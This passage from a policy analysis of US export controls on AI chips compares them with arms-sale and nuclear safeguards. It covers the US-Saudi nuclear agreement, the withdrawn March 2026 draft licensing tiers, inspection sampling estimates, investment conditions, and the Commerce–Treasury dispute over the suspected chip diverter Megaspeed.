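
Saudi Arabia, which accepted unpublished terms for its AI chips, also signed a nuclear agreement with the United States in July 2026, along with a separate bilateral safeguards agreement (World Nuclear News, *Saudi Arabia, USA sign nuclear agreements*, 2026). The nuclear agreement could lead to uranium enrichment in the kingdom, and critics fear a regional arms race (de Guzman, *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

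President Trump sent the U.S.-Saudi civil nuclear cooperation agreement to Congress on 24 August. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, objects in *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) that it doesn't require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol. The group says the bilateral arrangement appears to cover only the few sites where the two countries work together. American law discourages this omission but allows it. If a country has not put the Protocol into effect, the President must send Congress a report justifying the agreement and wait 90 days before submitting the required proliferation assessment.

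The Saudi case suggests that an important buyer can negotiate weaker inspection terms even in a field with decades of settled practice. But outsiders could at least identify the weakness, because the government published the main agreement and the safeguards text, though two side letters remain classified. The Commerce Department has published far less about the terms for Humain's chips. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecast on 3 December that the nuclear agreement would take effect later that month.

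### Five points of comparison

| | Arms | Nuclear goods | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | For government sales, terms signed by the recipient government; the law can bar further sales after a serious breach | An agreement between governments, and the recipient's own agreement with the IAEA | Mostly duties on companies, which can lapse; few government promises are public |
| Ease of counting | Good in peacetime, because sensitive items have serial numbers | Good for whole fuel assemblies, poor for powders and liquids | Good, but one site may hold tens of thousands |
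| Ease of moving | Easy for a portable missile, hard for a warship | Reactors stay put; used fuel needs heavy shielding | Easy |
| Visibility of misuse | Often visible in combat | A bomb test is detectable worldwide; secret enrichment is harder to find | Very low |
| Dependence on the supplier after delivery | High for advanced aircraft, low for rifles | Moderate; reactors need fuel, but other countries may sell it | Low for chips already running, high for newer ones |

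Chips are closer to portable missiles than to reactors in how easily they can be moved. An eight-processor H200 server weighs about 130 kg, so the 95 servers needed to hold 758 chips weigh around 12 tonnes and would fit in one or two lorries. Used fuel from a power reactor travels in casks that can weigh more than 100 tonnes each, and its radiation makes it dangerous to steal.

Misuse of weapons often becomes public without an inspection. American officials learned of 12 of the incidents on the Defense Department's list from news reports or social media, three times as many as the agency's own compliance visits uncovered. Bombs leave fragments that experts can identify. Training a model for a weapons laboratory leaves no such evidence and doesn't change how the data centre looks from outside. Journalists have exposed some chip deals, but mostly by finding documents or people willing to talk.

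The supplier's influence after delivery varies more within each field than the table shows. An army can use American rifles for decades, but an air force with F-35s depends on continuing American support. Chips go out of date faster than either, so a threat to withhold the next generation may have more effect on an AI company than on a government that already has the weapons it needs.

### Where the comparison fails

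The comparison fails above all because someone in another country can use a chip without moving it. An intact seal on a missile in its certified store shows that nobody has fired it, but a customer in Shenzhen may be using a processor while an inspector looks at it in its rack. Even a perfect version of Golden Sentry's annual count would not detect this remote use.

The standard arms clause would also not cover much of the cloud access to chips. It forbids the buyer to transfer "title to, or possession of" a weapon without consent, and a cloud customer receives neither. A supplier government that copied the wording into a chip agreement would have to rely on the separate limit on permitted uses, which might not exclude ordinary commercial rental. The government would do better to require consent for access as well.

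Nuclear agreements are a closer precedent for AI chips than arms sales, because some of their conditions also cover what the recipient makes with the equipment. A country with an American reactor can sell the electricity to its neighbours, but it needs American consent to extract the plutonium that forms in the fuel. For AI chips, the nearest equivalent to the plutonium is a trained model's weights. The January 2026 rule for China already restricts transfers of weights from the licensed chips.

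Stocktaking can detect missing plutonium but not the copying of a model's weights. If someone removes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, a good enough measurement will show that the store holds 8 kg less. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors would have to look for the copying itself in the data centre's network logs, which might not show what an encrypted transfer contained.

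## How strict should the terms for large shipments be?

A government that buys American missiles or reactors can read most of the terms in advance, because a statute or a manual sets them. Large buyers of AI chips have no such standard. The Commerce Department came closest to writing one in a draft rule that became public on 5 March 2026, but it withdrew the draft on 13 March. The objections to the draft still show what the sides disagree about.

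### The draft of March 2026

Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) first reported that companies would need US permission for virtually all AI chip exports, to any country. Alper and Nellis of Reuters saw a document that set the terms by size. The costs below assume $50,000 a chip.

| Size | Rough cost | Terms in the document Reuters saw |
|---|---|---|
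| Under 1,000 chips | Up to $50 million | Could still need a licence, unless the exporter monitors the chips and the recipient uses software that prevents linking them to others in a cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Up to $5 billion | Assurances from the recipient's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Up to $10 billion | Possible visits by US export control officials as well |
| 200,000 or more | $10 billion and up | Investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees |

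Other accounts differ on the top tier. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting, says that a buyer of more than 200,000 chips would have needed both strict security assurances from its government and "matching investment" in American AI. Reuters describes these conditions as alternatives. Tom's Hardware also describes a step that Reuters does not mention, in which anyone wanting more than 1,000 chips would have needed approval before the exporter could obtain a licence.

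The accounts also use different units, with Reuters counting chips and Fudan counting Nvidia GB300s or their equivalent in computing power. Measured by TPP, 1,000 GB300s equal about 3,790 H200s, so an operator with 2,000 H200s would be in the lowest tier by Fudan's count and the next tier up by Reuters's. It is also unclear whether the limits applied to each site, company or country. If they applied to each site, a company could have avoided the top tier by splitting 300,000 chips between two sites.

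The AI Diffusion Rule had sorted buyers mainly by country and exempted 18 allies from most limits. The draft sorted buyers by size and covered the allies too. Tom's Hardware notes that the earlier rule never required buyers to invest in the United States, though it let a government raise its country's cap from 50,000 chips to 100,000 by signing an agreement.

The draft did not cover model weights, according to Alper and Nellis. A buyer in the top tier could therefore have trained a leading model and sent the weights abroad without breaking any term in the draft. In November BIS also deleted the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster.

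Freifeld reported that the Commerce Department had sent the draft to other agencies in late February under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation". After the withdrawal, a US official said it "was always a draft and remains a draft".

### Checking the largest sites

People such as Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made the security case for the draft. He told Reuters that the rule could help the government deal with diversion to China and make the most powerful AI supercomputers more secure. Those supercomputers deserve the most attention because a customer can train a leading model on just one, and there are few enough for officials to visit them all. Checking them would also cost little compared with their price. One thousandth of the price of 200,000 chips is $10 million, which would pay for about 20 of the enforcement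 positions that BIS has requested.

But a requirement for "visits" means little until someone decides what the visitors should be able to detect. A random sample of 300 chips will probably reveal that 1 per cent are missing, however large the site. At a site with 200,000 chips, though, 1 per cent is 2,000 chips. Suppose the supplier government wants a 95 per cent chance of noticing that 200 of the latest chips have gone, which is about the amount of computing power at which the November 2026 rule on remote access begins to apply. The sample then has to grow with the site:

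checks needed ≈ 3 × chips on site ÷ chips missing

| Chips on site | Checks to notice 200 missing | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 15 | Just over 1 hour |
| 35,000 | About 525 | 44 hours |
| 100,000 | About 1,500 | 125 hours |
| 200,000 | About 3,000 | 250 hours |

Six inspectors could inspect the largest site in a little over a week. Signed replies from the chips would save most of that time, so it would be sensible for a strict rule for large sites to require both inspections and signed replies.

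Shipment size is a poorer guide to which chips will be diverted. An unknown trading company with 900 processors is more likely to resell them than Microsoft is with 90,000, yet the draft would have set lighter terms for the trading company. The software against linking would have made it harder for ten such companies to combine their chips into one large cluster, but it would not have stopped them from shipping the chips to Shanghai, where a new owner might be able to remove the software. The exporter also has a conflict of interest in monitoring its customers, since it earns money from them. A better rule for small buyers might add surprise visits to a random sample, with little-known companies more likely to be chosen.

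Some security analysts think certain sales would be unsafe under any inspection terms. Fudan cites Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who argued that the January 2026 terms for H200s could still greatly expand China's stock of computing power, because BIS would struggle to verify what happened to the chips after delivery. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* also calls the H200 policy hard to enforce, though it concedes that restrictions do real harm to American competitiveness. These analysts object mainly to the number of chips, and would still object if every chip stayed with the declared buyer.

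### Lost sales, delay and the pull of Chinese chips

Nvidia and AMD did not respond when Reuters asked about the draft. An unnamed industry source quoted in Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* criticised the draft as "diffusion 2.0". Nvidia's shares fell 1.7 per cent and AMD's 2 per cent on the day of the news, but shares often move that much in a day.

Chipmakers have a stronger argument about time. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute points out that advanced chips are at their best for only a short period before the next generation appears, so regulatory delay eats into the return. BIS took an average of about 62 days to process a licence application in 2025. If a buyer expects 100,000 chips to earn back their price over five years, a delay of that length uses up a noticeable part of their value:

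$5 billion ÷ 5 years × 62 ÷ 365 ≈ $170 million

Compared with that, 125 hours of inspection is a tiny burden. A supplier government could therefore be strict about inspections and still decide licences quickly, which would address much of the industry's complaint. It would need more licensing staff to decide quickly and still review applications properly.

The November 2026 rule suggests how suddenly a licence requirement can affect sales. A week after it took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told Dell, Supermicro and other partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). Nvidia stopped the shipments itself, and it was unclear whether the halt would continue once the companies had worked out how to comply.

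Officials who want American technology to spread objected to the draft for a different reason. A White House official told Axios that it did not reflect the administration's policy of encouraging exports of American AI. Fudan associates this view with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and with a wish to keep developers around the world using Nvidia's software. On this argument, a country that builds systems for its hospitals and ministries on American chips will find it hard to switch, so the United States will keep influence there that it would otherwise lose to Huawei.

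The American AI Exports Program puts that policy into practice. On 16 March, three days after the draft's withdrawal, the Commerce Department's export promotion agency announced it would accept proposals from groups of companies for 90 days from 1 April. Each group offers a package that can include chips, data storage, AI models, cybersecurity and applications. A "pre-set" group must cover every layer and keep its package on permanent offer, while an "on-demand" group forms for one deal and supplies only what that deal needs. The Secretary of Commerce chooses the groups after consulting the Secretaries of State and Energy, among others. According to Fudan University, William Kimmitt, the official in charge, argued that the United States can keep its lead in AI only if it can sell the technology to its allies.

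The executive order behind the program requires the packages to comply with export controls, so the program doesn't settle how strict the terms should be. But it could make the terms easier to enforce. If an American company runs the data centre as part of the package, BIS can demand records from a company it can punish.

The evidence that strict terms drive buyers to Chinese chips is weak so far. In China, the main example, buyers kept shifting to local suppliers after the United States loosened its terms, partly because Beijing held back H200s that Washington had approved. Chinese companies asked for more than 400,000 H200s in the summer of 2026, which suggests that local chipmakers could not meet demand at home and would have had few chips to export. In the Gulf, Humain promised to avoid Huawei's equipment and G42 says it uses only Western hardware, although both faced "rigorous" American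 requirements. Malaysia first responded to the November rule by asking how to comply.

Buyers could still shift away from American chips over several years as Huawei's output grows, and this evidence does not show how they would react to a kill switch or a flat refusal. A buyer that cannot get American chips has to look elsewhere, which it would have much less reason to do if it had to file a report twice a year.

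### Do lighter terms increase diversion?

Megaspeed operated in countries where most buyers without a Chinese parent then needed no licence. If investigators prove that it sent chips to China, the case will support the view that chips are diverted through countries with the lightest terms. Catalini and Rugaber report in *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT* that the company said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such exports.

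Even a proven case would not show how much of the diversion the light terms caused. South-East Asia has close trade links with China and a great many new data centres, so smugglers might have chosen it anyway. Smuggling is also profitable because of the strict controls on China. To separate these causes, BIS would have to check a random selection of similar buyers in countries with and without a licence requirement and publish how often chips were missing. It has not published such a comparison. Listed companies in the UAE have needed no licence since July 2026, but the July rule added no reporting duties, so a lack of known cases there would prove very little.

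Lighter terms make diversion harder to detect, and probably easier to attempt. Without a licence application, BIS has no routine chance to question the buyer before shipment, and without reports it has less to compare with the chips on site. But stricter terms would not have helped in the Megaspeed case if the department responsible for them chose not to act. BIS began investigating the company in 2024 and, by several accounts, other departments spent months urging it to put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

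### Investment as a condition

The Commerce Department defended its discussions in March by pointing to the Gulf, where Saudi Arabia and the UAE had both agreed to invest in the United States. It said officials were considering "formalizing that approach". According to the document Reuters saw, the administration had required government assurances from Saudi Arabia before the kingdom could buy advanced chips, a detail of the deal that the department's own announcement had left out.

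Khan feared that a worldwide licence requirement would be used for bargaining with allies "rather than for security". But the two purposes partly overlap. If every 200,000 chips abroad were matched by 200,000 more in the United States, at least half the new computing power would be on American soil. The AI Diffusion Rule pursued a similar aim by making some companies keep most of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries. An investor with billions of dollars in American data centres also has a reason to keep its promises, because a US court can reach that property.

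If a partner breaks its promises, a supplier government that cuts off its chips may lose the partner's investment as well, and the officials who negotiated that investment will not want to be responsible for ending it. Fudan puts the UAE's investment commitment at about $1.4 trillion over a decade. BIS cited Emirati investment as one of its reasons for the July 2026 rule, under which G42's reporting duties probably lapsed. That is the best evidence that investment can weaken security terms, though BIS gave the UAE's military help as its main reason and might have relaxed the rules for that alone.

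Accounts of the March draft differ on whether the largest buyers had to provide both investment and security guarantees, or just one of them. If both were required, the investment would have been an added cost. If either was enough, a rich buyer could have avoided the guarantees by investing, and the largest clusters might have had weaker security terms than the middle tier. A future rule could reduce this risk by having officials decide whether a buyer is safe before anyone discusses what it will invest.

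### Equal treatment and published terms

Recipients disagree about what equal treatment would mean. The March draft was fairer than the AI Diffusion Rule in that a Dutch company and a Malaysian one would have faced the same thresholds. But the Netherlands would have lost an exemption, and the investment condition would have favoured countries with large sovereign wealth funds. The Straits Times reported that Malaysia's prime minister has asked for a different kind of equality, in which American conditions do not extend to investors from China and elsewhere.

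Fudan objects on grounds of sovereignty, arguing that inspections and disclosure rules would turn a data centre on European soil into something like an American "enclave". Its example is Nscale, a British company that has planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s. Nscale would have had to open its sites to American scrutiny or go without chips. Fudan is a Chinese university and has no reason to make American terms sound attractive, but European companies could reasonably raise the same objection. The tiers were also abrupt. On Reuters' account, Nscale would have faced the investment condition but could have avoided it by ordering one chip fewer.

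Recipients also want to know the rules before they build. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls in Malaysia for better guidance on the new licence requirements. According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that his officials were struggling to enforce the American rules because they lacked proper records of who was buying chips. The United States was in effect expecting Malaysia to police these companies, and he asked it for their names.

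In a memo for the Middle East Institute, Soliman calls for officials to publish the requirements behind the G42 and Humain approvals, set a timetable from approval to delivery, and draw up common terms that other countries could adopt. He argues that public standards would hold every trusted partner to the same security level. With published terms, outsiders could also check whether a favoured buyer had received easier ones.

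There are reasons to keep some of this secret. Licence applications contain commercial information, and details of a site's security would help a thief. Axios reports that President Trump sees chip exports as a bargaining tool, and publishing an agreement would show the next buyer exactly what the last one had conceded.

Governments could publish the reporting schedule and the right to visit without exposing commercial secrets or weakening site security. They could even publish the sampling method, as long as the selected serial numbers stay secret until the inspectors arrive. Keeping these terms secret does help negotiators, but it does so by letting them treat similar buyers differently, which is what recipients complain about. The US-Saudi nuclear agreement suggests a workable compromise, with the main terms in public and sensitive details in confidential letters. BIS could then give importers'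 names to the Malaysian customs service in confidence.

### The split in Washington

Administration officials have disagreed over these questions all year. The March draft was 129 pages long and was BIS's sixth version, according to Axios, and it could not have left the Commerce Department without Secretary Howard Lutnick's signature. The White House official's criticism came within days. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views inside the administration on how to combine AI leadership with security.

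By November Lutnick was arguing the opposite case. Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop*, citing six unnamed sources, that President Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, resisted pressure to carry it out. At the November meeting Lutnick reportedly warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, wanted to go ahead with the action. A Commerce Department spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick.

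Bessent made part of the dispute public on 13 November. *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying that his department and three others had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that "Commerce has the pen". Commerce only partly controls the process, however. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a listing as a joint decision by a committee that Commerce leads and that includes State, Defense and Energy. Under the EAR, a majority of that committee can add a company, but BIS still has to publish the change.

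Two days later, BIS released its remote access rule with a statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely disclaim authorship of their own regulations. So soon after Bessent's interview, the wording looks like an attempt to make clear who would be responsible for the consequences, though BIS may have meant to give credit.

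The Treasury and Commerce have each been strict on some questions and lenient on others. On 20 November Bessent said that the United States needed no further restrictions on sales of older Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Lutnick's department had drafted a licence requirement in March for almost the whole world. Lutnick's positions are easier to reconcile if he was worried about Beijing's reaction, because the March draft would mostly have burdened allies and partners, while listing Megaspeed risked a quarrel with China. On 16 November President Trump said Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and added that he understood both sides, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

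Many members of Congress from both parties no longer trust the administration to set the terms alone. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, accused the Commerce Department of failing to enforce its own controls, in a letter published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, threatened to compel Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify after he withdrew from a hearing planned for 10 December, according to *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Scott also ordered documents on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro to be preserved. Lutnick is now due to testify on 17 December, as EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia’s China-Related Chip Risks* (2026) reports.

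The best argument for putting terms into statute is that a department could not then drop them as part of the next trade deal, because only Congress could change them. G42's reporting duties probably ended because BIS changed a regulation. One Senate bill would let Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China, much as it already reviews large arms sales.

Statutes also have drawbacks. Fudan describes the GAIN AI Act, which would stop chipmakers from exporting chips with a TPP above 4,800 until they had met American demand. That would cover even the six-year-old A100, whose TPP is 4,992, and Congress would have to pass another law to raise the threshold. The bill would also help American customers waiting for chips, but it would not help inspectors find missing ones.
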